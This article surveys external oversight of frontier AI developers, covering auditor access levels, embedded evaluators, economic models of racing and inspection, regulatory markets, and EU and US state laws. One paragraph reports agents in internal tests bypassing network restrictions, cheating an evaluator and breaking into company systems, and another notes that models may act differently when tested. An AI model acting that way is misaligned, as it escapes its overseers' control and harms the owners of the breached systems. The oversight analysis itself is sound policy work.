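# External oversight of AI companies that control large data and computing resources

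## What external oversight means and which companies it concerns

External oversight of an AI company means that people it does not control check its research and products. These people may be civil servants, hired auditors, academics, or staff of a non-profit who work inside the company's offices, and they may or may not have legal power. Such oversight mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are few of them. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars in data, specialist labour and computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The companies that can pay decide largely by themselves what to train, what to use in-house and what to release.

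People disagree on three questions about external oversight. The first is whether outsiders should check this work at all, given that the companies know their own systems best and keep some details secret for sound commercial or security reasons. The second is what form the checks should take, from a published document to a licence that a regulator can refuse. The third is how a regulator with fewer specialists and less computing power than the company could judge the evidence the company provides.

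### How a large model is made, and where an outsider could look in

Developers start by gathering an immense amount of data from across the internet. They then delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. An outsider examining this stage would mostly read records of which sources the company used, what it removed, and how much dangerous or personal material got past the filters.

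The next stage is pre-training. A model is a network whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights, which the training software changes slightly whenever the model gets an example wrong. A pre-training run covers billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some developers own the chips and others rent them. The machines' logs show the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations, and some laws attach duties to a model once that number passes a threshold. Chip makers and cloud companies can also see the size of a customer's order, but not necessarily what the customer trains.

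Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialized for any particular task. In post-training, developers train the model on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, using people's preferences for some tasks and automatic checks for others, such as mathematics and code. They repeatedly test and adjust the model, then build it into a system with content filters, web access and often software that lets it act as an agent, planning and carrying out tasks on a computer. At this stage, an outsider could read transcripts of the training and tests, try saved copies of the unfinished model (checkpoints), or test the filters separately from the model.

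Companies often use models in their own research and operations before releasing them to customers, sometimes long before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out these internal systems as an area where outsiders know especially little. After release, anyone can test the product, while the company collects complaints, usage data and reports of failures.

Until recently, outside testers often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late or too narrow. Severe failures can begin during internal use. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

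Apollo was referring to an incident at OpenAI that *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Apollo, whose business is evaluating models, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it has a stake in the conclusion. The incident still supports the argument, because the problems arose in training and internal tests, which a check on the final version does not cover.

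### Verification, evaluation and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several activities that people often confuse. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, for instance that a training run used as much computing power as the company declared. Evaluation means measuring or analysing some property of a model or a company, such as how well a model can help someone break into a computer network. An evaluator can therefore find a problem that the company made no claim about. The term "assessment" covers both verification and evaluation.

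An audit is more formal. A qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives other people some assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In a third-party audit, the party is independent and has access to non-public information. Putting questions to a model for a week is an evaluation of the model rather than an audit of the company.

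An audit also can't be more demanding than the standards it uses. If a company promises only to consider safety before release, an auditor can confirm that it did, but the public learns very little. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply outside standards, including informal best practice, as well as the company's own promises.

None of these activities gives anyone the power to halt a project. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different people hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects the three. They use "control" only for cases where an identifiable person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. Much of what is called oversight does not meet this definition.

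### How much an outsider can see

An evaluator with black-box access can send requests to a model and read its outputs, but cannot see how the model produced them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum access an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. However, black-box access has serious limits. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss a dangerous ability. They may also mistake a refusal for an inability. A company can fix that second problem by giving evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

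Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The evaluator may see the probability that the model gives to each possible next piece of text, or may train the model further on chosen data, which can reveal abilities that ordinary questioning does not. White-box access gives the evaluator the full model, including its weights and the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this allows stronger attacks and a better understanding of the model. They add a category called "outside-the-box" access, for material around the model: code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. Brundage and colleagues extend this much further, to computing logs, board minutes, internal emails, staff interviews and attendance at meetings.

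The labels are not quite settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts seeing the model's written-out reasoning as black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Readers of an evaluation report therefore need a list of what the evaluators had access to, as well as the label.

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with the information that comes with it, and propose three levels:

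- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information, such as the company's bare assertions about its own test results. They think it might suit a minor update.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, including the methods and sample sizes of the company's tests. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** is white-box access with full internal test reports and controlled searches of the training data. It might suit a step change in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the result.

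Outside evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about one week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

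Deeper access creates security risks for the company. A skilled evaluator may work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities alone, and white-box access could in an extreme case help someone reconstruct the weights. Charnock and colleagues think companies can contain most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, having evaluators work on site and giving them accounts that expire.

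Brundage and colleagues instead grade how far a sceptical reader can trust an audit's conclusion. The lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels" corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

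### The forms that oversight can take

The table sets out the main forms. Several of them can apply to one company at the same time.

| Form | Who checks | What they see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published disclosure | Anyone: researchers, journalists, customers | What the company chooses, or the law obliges it, to publish | Nothing themselves; a regulator may punish omissions where a statute requires publication |
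| Incident reporting | A government office that receives the reports | The company's account of a particular failure | A report by a deadline, if a statute sets one |
| Third-party audit | An independent body, usually one that the company hires and pays | Non-public records, systems and staff, within the agreed scope | Only what the contract or a statute provides |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors who work inside the company | Nearly what employees see, including training and internal deployment | Usually nothing; they can warn and publish, subject to any redaction right (the company's contractual right to remove non-public information) |
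| Government testing before release | A state body such as the UK AI Security Institute or CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI until 2026) | The model before the public gets it, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Little where testing is voluntary; a government may hold other powers over release |
| Licensing | A regulator with statutory authority | Whatever it demands as a condition of permission | It can refuse, limit or withdraw permission |
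| Reporting by cloud and chip suppliers | Suppliers, who report to a government | Who buys how much computing power, and seldom what for | The report alone stops nothing; a government can order suppliers to cut off a customer if the law allows |
| Supervision by data-protection and competition authorities | Existing regulators with general powers | Documents and data that they demand in an investigation | Fines, orders to stop using personal data, conditions on mergers or conduct |

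The right-hand column contains little for most of the forms designed specifically for AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that, at most laboratories, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but cannot stop anything. The weaker forms can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed. These fixes depended on the developers' willingness to make them.

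Often the company also decides whether a check takes place. Many developers publish a safety framework, which states which severe risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. Among the frameworks compared in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), those of Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 contain firm commitments to outside reviews of compliance. Others promise audits only "as deemed appropriate", or cover security alone.

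Embedded evaluators are the newest form of external oversight, and their access varies with the contract. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors a month later. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings have no influence on a company's decisions.

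### Where the question came from

In the 2010s, companies usually responded to worries about AI by appointing their own committees. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, but did not publish the names of the board's members. In March 2019 Google announced an advisory council of outsiders, then dissolved it about a week later after employees objected to one of the appointments. Researchers meanwhile looked to auditing in other industries, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) addressed how to design a whole system of third-party audits for AI. In July 2023, months after ChatGPT had made the technology famous, seven American companies made legally non-binding promises to the White House, including that independent experts would help test their models before release. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and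 California and New York enacted AI laws in 2025.

Companies continued to make voluntary promises alongside the statutes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress at the frontier and committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging independent audits and internal controls. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as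 a continuation of self-regulation.

The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### The companies mainly concerned at the end of 2026

The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly develop models, and both depend on other companies for much of their computing power. Google trains models, designs its own chips and rents out computing power. Nvidia develops some models but matters mainly because it sells the chips on which most of the industry trains. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the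 Trump AI accord*. Both rent computing power to developers on a very large scale and also train their own models. The table has a row for suppliers because the company that holds the machines is often not the one that trains the model.

Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a new company can quickly join the group of frontier AI companies and an established one can drop out.

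A list of American signatories also leaves out much of the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes among its examples of language systems five Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large) and one from the French company Mistral. These developers have published the weights of many of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can examine those models from the inside without asking permission, which no outsider can do with the leading closed models. The weights do not show how the company chose its training data, what it runs internally or who approved the release, and the company cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

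## Theoretical arguments for and against outside oversight

A standard economic argument for oversight is that a company spends on safety only as long as the spending benefits the company, so it spends too little on preventing harm to others. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, for example, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and the developer keeps what it earned from the model. On this argument, an outside body that could make the developer spend more on safety would reduce the total harm.

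The argument assumes that the harm falls on outsiders rather than the company, which isn't always true. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), a critique of proposals for licences and audits, points out that companies often fix their products unprompted when users can see the improvement. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes weak incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers had predicted some prominent recent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. Market incentives had not been enough to prevent these incidents.

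The argument for outside oversight is strong for harm to third parties and weak for faults that paying customers notice. It doesn't depend on the company's size, because a small company with a dangerous model can do as much damage as a large one and has less money to compensate the victims.

### Information that only the company has

Outsiders can't judge whether a system is safe without evidence that the company holds, and the company has an interest in presenting that evidence favourably. Someone independent should therefore examine it. An essay in Fortune (2026) draws an analogy with drug makers, which don't get the final say on whether their own trial results are good enough.

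Brundage and colleagues think it would not be enough for companies to publish the evidence, because they have good reasons to keep many of the details confidential and because most readers could not interpret them. This argument applies to companies of any size. It shows only that someone should check the evidence, which need not be a government. Miles Brundage, who now runs an auditing institute, told Fortune that large businesses might demand audits before they buy AI models. But these buyers would be checking for risks to themselves, not to third parties such as the hospital in the first example.

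### Competition that rewards cutting checks

A company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to one that doesn't. If every company tries to avoid that loss, all of them may test less than they would prefer as a group, and none can fix the problem alone.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works this out for N laboratories racing towards an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to put into making models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the business of all of them, and an early arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. In equilibrium, a laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

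Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each laboratory counts only its own Nth of the danger it adds. With three laboratories and Gan's figures, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, of which the contest for the prize supplies 7.5 points. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint profit would accept the delay at 0.25%. The racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, and under the common rule they take 69 months with a probability of 6%.

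These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The model can't show that competition is what drives real companies.

In Gan's model, when every laboratory must raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories respond by racing harder, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Gan concludes that the White House accord, which provides for audits but does not limit speed, can lower risk but will not slow the race.

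Oversight might still help by letting rivals see what each other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race or pause. They race when the hazard is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both stable outcomes, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped, and they end up in a war of attrition when they can't observe each other well. An inspector who could credibly report that a rival had paused would be useful even without the power to impose fines.

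Some behavioural evidence also fits the theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponent's previous move. However, playing a game is very different from sitting on a company board.

Competition alone is not enough to cause a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies compete fiercely and rarely end up in one, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes to approval rules, liability and buyers who prefer proven products. The argument therefore applies to AI only while those restraints are weak. It depends on how close a company's rivals are, and only indirectly on the company's size. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

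### Private power without public accountability

The argument from power applies even if the companies are careful and nobody gets hurt. Some decisions about AI are choices between values, such as how much unfairness to accept in exchange for efficiency. In a democracy, people who make such choices for everyone should answer to the public, but company executives answer to their boards and owners. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) calls this a "democratic deficit" and finds it in industry standards as well. Its example is a 2021 technical document that gives statistical measures of bias in AI, although judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as bias in the rest of the economy.

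This argument depends on the company's size. A company's values are mostly its own affair if it has few users and they can easily leave, but not if millions of people and businesses rely on it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models part of this difference as a switching cost. The harder it is for customers to leave a supplier, the less their monitoring can make it reduce risks. Control of scarce computing power and data raises the switching cost because it leaves customers with fewer alternatives.

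Auditing a company against its own promises does not answer this argument. The remedy has to include goals set by a public body. A government that sets these goals gains power over the technology, so courts and legislatures need to restrain the government too.

### The early case for licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for government licences, based on three features of the technology. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may miss them. Users keep finding ways around safeguards after release. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

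If a dangerous model can escape before anyone knows it is dangerous, a regulator that acts only after release will act too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted safety standards, reporting to regulators, and a means of enforcement, which might be either a licensing system or an authority that can issue fines. A developer would have to show that it met the standards before releasing a model widely, and perhaps also before training one. They compared the requirement before training to American rules under which experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights. A licence required only for release would not have covered the 2026 incident at OpenAI, which began in internal tests.

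They also thought licences were justified only for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, and warned that reliable tests did not yet exist. Without such tests, a regulator has no sound basis for granting or refusing a licence.

*Beyond Training* (2026) observes that the voluntary alternative binds only those who sign, so it can't constrain a company that stays out or someone who adapts an open-weight model at home.

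### Objections and replies

Some of the 2023 paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have been among the first to need licences. Critics of regulation see a danger in such ties. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the industry, is especially likely where technology moves fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials must ask those companies for expertise, conditions that describe AI well.

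The usual reply to the risk of regulatory capture is to design the regulator to resist it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating staff, imposing waiting periods before regulators can work for the companies they regulated, and involving many interest groups in rule-making. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers capping the share of staff with industry experience. Such rules reduce the risk without removing it, and they also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, so a regulator well protected against capture may know less. The risk of capture does not mean that no oversight would be better, since the company would then decide alone. But a captured overseer can do harm of its own by reassuring people who would otherwise have been suspicious.

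Lack of skill is a separate objection, because even an honest regulator may not understand what it sees. *Nirvana AI Governance* rightly points out that listing the failings of companies doesn't prove that officials would do better. A licence helps a little by putting the burden of proof on the developer, but the regulator still needs enough specialists to recognise bad evidence.

One objection to outside oversight is that it can protect incumbents, because compliance has fixed costs that a large company can spread over more revenue. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies, and propose subsidies for smaller ones. The objection is weaker at the frontier, where a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars building a model can probably afford an audit. Most of the damage would therefore come from thresholds low enough to catch much smaller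 developers. In Gan's model, the race is less dangerous when fewer laboratories compete, so a rule that kept newcomers out could lower the risk of catastrophe while making the problem of private power worse.

Outside oversight increases the risk of leaks, because every overseer with access is another person who can lose or sell a secret. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers who test their security. Regulators can also avoid storing what they don't need. The harm depends on what leaks. In Gan's model, laboratories that published all their capability findings at once would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated, because none could get ahead. The model leaves out foreign rivals, and its result doesn't lessen the concern about stolen weights, which a thief can use directly.

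The objection about *slower progress and foreign rivals* depends on three premises: oversight causes delay, competitors abroad escape similar delay, and falling behind them is worse than the harm that oversight prevents. A licence that a company has to wait for does cause delay, but evaluators who work alongside the developers cause much less. The second premise, as usually stated, is too simple. Hadfield and Clark cite a Chinese technical standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. China's rules serve political control as well as safety, and their effect on cost and quality is unknown, but they do constrain Chinese companies.

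The third premise depends on how large the risks are, which theory can't determine. If a country does fall behind by acting alone, that is a reason to seek common rules with other countries as well as a reason for less oversight.

A badly set rule can also make things worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it. If the law sets a low safety minimum for the finished product, the developer can cut its own safety work and leave the specialist to make up the difference, which may make the product less safe than it would have been without the law. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that moderate audits of the original developer's model help, while very strict ones may drive the developer out of the market. Both results support checking the companies that train the models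 as well as those that adapt them.

### When does breaking a rule pay?

Suppose a company can save $20 million by skipping a required safety measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the condition under which a company that cares only about money will comply:

saving < detection probability × (fine + other losses if caught)

If a company would gain $20 million by breaking a rule and has a 50% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $0.5 million. The company would come out $19.5 million ahead on average, and the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. If the fine were instead 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of $10 billion would face a fine of $300 million. The expected cost would be $150 million, which exceeds the gain, so the company would comply. Unlike a fixed fine, a percentage fine rises with the company's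 turnover. Current laws contain fines of both types.

The prospect of losing business can deter a company even when the fine is small. At a detection probability of 0.5, the fine and the lost business together must exceed $40 million, so with a $1 million fine the company must expect to lose more than $39 million in business. This deterrent requires somebody to tell customers about the finding, and a confidential finding might cost the company nothing beyond the fine.

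Under liability, a court awards damages when harm occurs, whether or not an inspector noticed the breach beforehand. If skipping the measure adds a 1% chance of paying $1 billion in damages, the expected cost rises by $10 million.

| Fine | Business lost if caught | Expected liability | Total expected cost | Gain from breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | None | None | $0.5 million | $19.5 million |
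| $300 million | None | None | $150 million | −$130 million |
| $1 million | $30 million | None | $15.5 million | $4.5 million |
| $1 million | $30 million | $10 million | $25.5 million | −$5.5 million |

However, a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest catastrophes, which are the ones that worry people most.

The detection probability of 0.5 is an assumption, and even a very large fine can fail to deter a company if auditors can't recognise faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a company with 20 safety controls. An auditor inspects eight each year and recognises 80% of the faults in those eight. The chance of catching a given fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32% a year, and about 69% over three annual audits. If the systems are so hard to understand that the auditor recognises only 10% of the faults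 in the inspected controls, the annual chance falls to 4%. The expected cost of a $300 million fine then falls to $12 million, and skipping the $20 million measure is again cheaper than adopting it.

So far, the inspector has had a fixed success rate. In the *inspection game*, the inspector also chooses whether to inspect. Inspections cost money, so an inspector who expects the company to comply would rather not inspect, but a company that expects no inspection would rather cheat. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so each has to be unpredictable. If inspections always reveal a breach, the equilibrium probability of inspection in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) is the company's gain from cheating divided by the penalty. With a $20 million gain and a $300 million penalty, the inspector would check about 7% of the time.

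In theory, the company's rate of cheating doesn't depend on the fine. It equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for finding a breach. If an inspection costs $2 million and a discovery is worth $10 million to the inspector, the company cheats 20% of the time. Raising the fine only leads the inspector to inspect less often. The literature review in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that higher penalties in laboratory experiments did reduce inspections, but also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. The practical lesson is to commit to inspections in advance. A law that requires an audit every year does this by removing the inspector's option not to inspect. Giving the job to a separate inspector with its own rewards can also create this commitment, though that inspector may then collude with the company.

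### Why an auditor might be lenient

An auditor that the company chooses and pays can profit from colluding with it even without a bribe. Suppose the auditor expects $10 million in future profit from keeping a client, and an honest but harsh report would lower the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. That report would cost it $4 million in expected profit. If overlooking the fault carries a 5% chance that someone later traces a failure to the audit, at a cost to the auditor of $20 million, the expected cost of leniency is only $1 million. The auditor can be lenient without lying, by running fewer tests, accepting a doubtful explanation or choosing milder words. Companies can also shop around, so lenient auditors win more of the work.

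One remedy is to check auditors' work. In the model in *Audit the Auditors* (2026), auditors work harder when the people who rely on their reports have more reason to verify them, because auditors are then more likely to be punished for wrongly giving a clean report. In the example above, a body that re-examined a quarter of all audits and found whatever the auditor had missed would raise the expected cost of leniency to at least $5 million. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" similar to the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies.

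Another remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. A plan in Tech Policy Press would have a common fund do both, so that a harsh report would no longer put an auditor's next contract at risk. A field trial with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar change.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, first proposed keeping the private auditors and their competition but putting a government above them. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be among the companies regulated. Clark and Hadfield want to address two problems: governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules, and industry lacks the democratic authority to write them alone.

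In the version that Hadfield and Clark published in 2026, the government decides what regulation must achieve. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, after testing whether their methods achieve it. Each AI developer must hire one of them and can switch to another. The private regulators set technical requirements, monitor the developer and can impose fines. They compete on cost and efficiency but not, in principle, on strictness, because the government suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the public goals. Competition would also draw investment into better testing tools. Hadfield and Clark doubt governments can build these tools.

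Their example is the risk that terrorists could use a frontier model to make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would decide which testers deserve a licence, based on whether their work justifies high confidence that a model does not make such weapons easier to produce. The group would make the standard more specific as the science improved.

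The main criticism is that the developer still chooses and pays its regulator. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises a family of proposals on these grounds, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat to win business. They also warn that governments may neglect their own role, as when no government body formally oversaw the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and when the American aviation authority had too little money to oversee Boeing properly. They answer that the government must watch results closely and be willing to revoke licences, and that rival regulators will have reason to expose each other's cheating.

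That answer works best where the government can count results. For example, it can compare accident rates among self-driving cars to see which regulator's clients crash most. It can't wait for results with rare catastrophes such as biological attacks, so it has to judge the quality of the regulators' tests, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. If it judges badly, the regulators can compete on leniency after all.

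There may also be too few AI companies to support competing private regulators. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies, but only six companies signed the White House accord. If three regulators divided those six evenly, each would have two clients, and losing one might cost a regulator half its income. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three developers would be too few to sustain a competitive market.

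Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, partly accepts the point in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property, and says a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, likewise write that private governance can't do everything a government can.

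Some versions of outside oversight would also reward certified developers with protection from lawsuits, as a failed California bill proposed. In the inspection game, this protection removes expected liability from the company's costs, which makes a lenient certificate more valuable to the company and increases the danger to everyone else.

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to be strict. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours insurance because the industry already exists and governments know how to regulate it, whereas rival schemes would need new institutions. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers also lack information. They often can't see which models their customers use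 or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they can't price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' safeguards. An insurer would therefore need someone to inspect the developer before setting a premium, but it could choose and pay that inspector itself.

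## What laws and agreements now require

Since 2024, the European Union, South Korea and three American states have passed laws governing the companies that train the largest AI models. These laws set out what a company must do and how a government may respond to a breach, but their texts are not evidence that companies comply. The laws differ most on whether someone outside the company must examine the evidence and how heavily they penalize violations.

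In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an early bill that was stricter than most of what followed. It would have required yearly third-party audits of developers of the most expensive models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

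Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The developer does all of this itself, and the article does not require it to hire an auditor.

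Article 92 of the EU AI Act provides an outside check by allowing the AI Office to evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are strong by the standards of AI law, but the AI Office has no duty to use them on any schedule, so Article 92 lacks the advance commitment required in the inspection game.

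Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access for an evaluation, so a company can't escape a large fine by hiding the evidence. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

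A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details of Article 55. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The Code also sets deadlines for what Article 55 requires "without undue delay", ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55 and show by other means that they do.

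The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the EU institutions debated in 2026, mainly concern delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The Commission's proposal did not change the 10^25 threshold or the duties in Article 55.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

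California's SB 53 requires no audit. When a large developer releases a new model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks, but it may lawfully use none. The law protects employees who report dangers, so it relies partly on insiders to reveal what an auditor might otherwise find. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents within 15 days but face no fine under the statute if they don't.

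New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

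Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Until then, a developer can comply with all three state laws without an independent audit.

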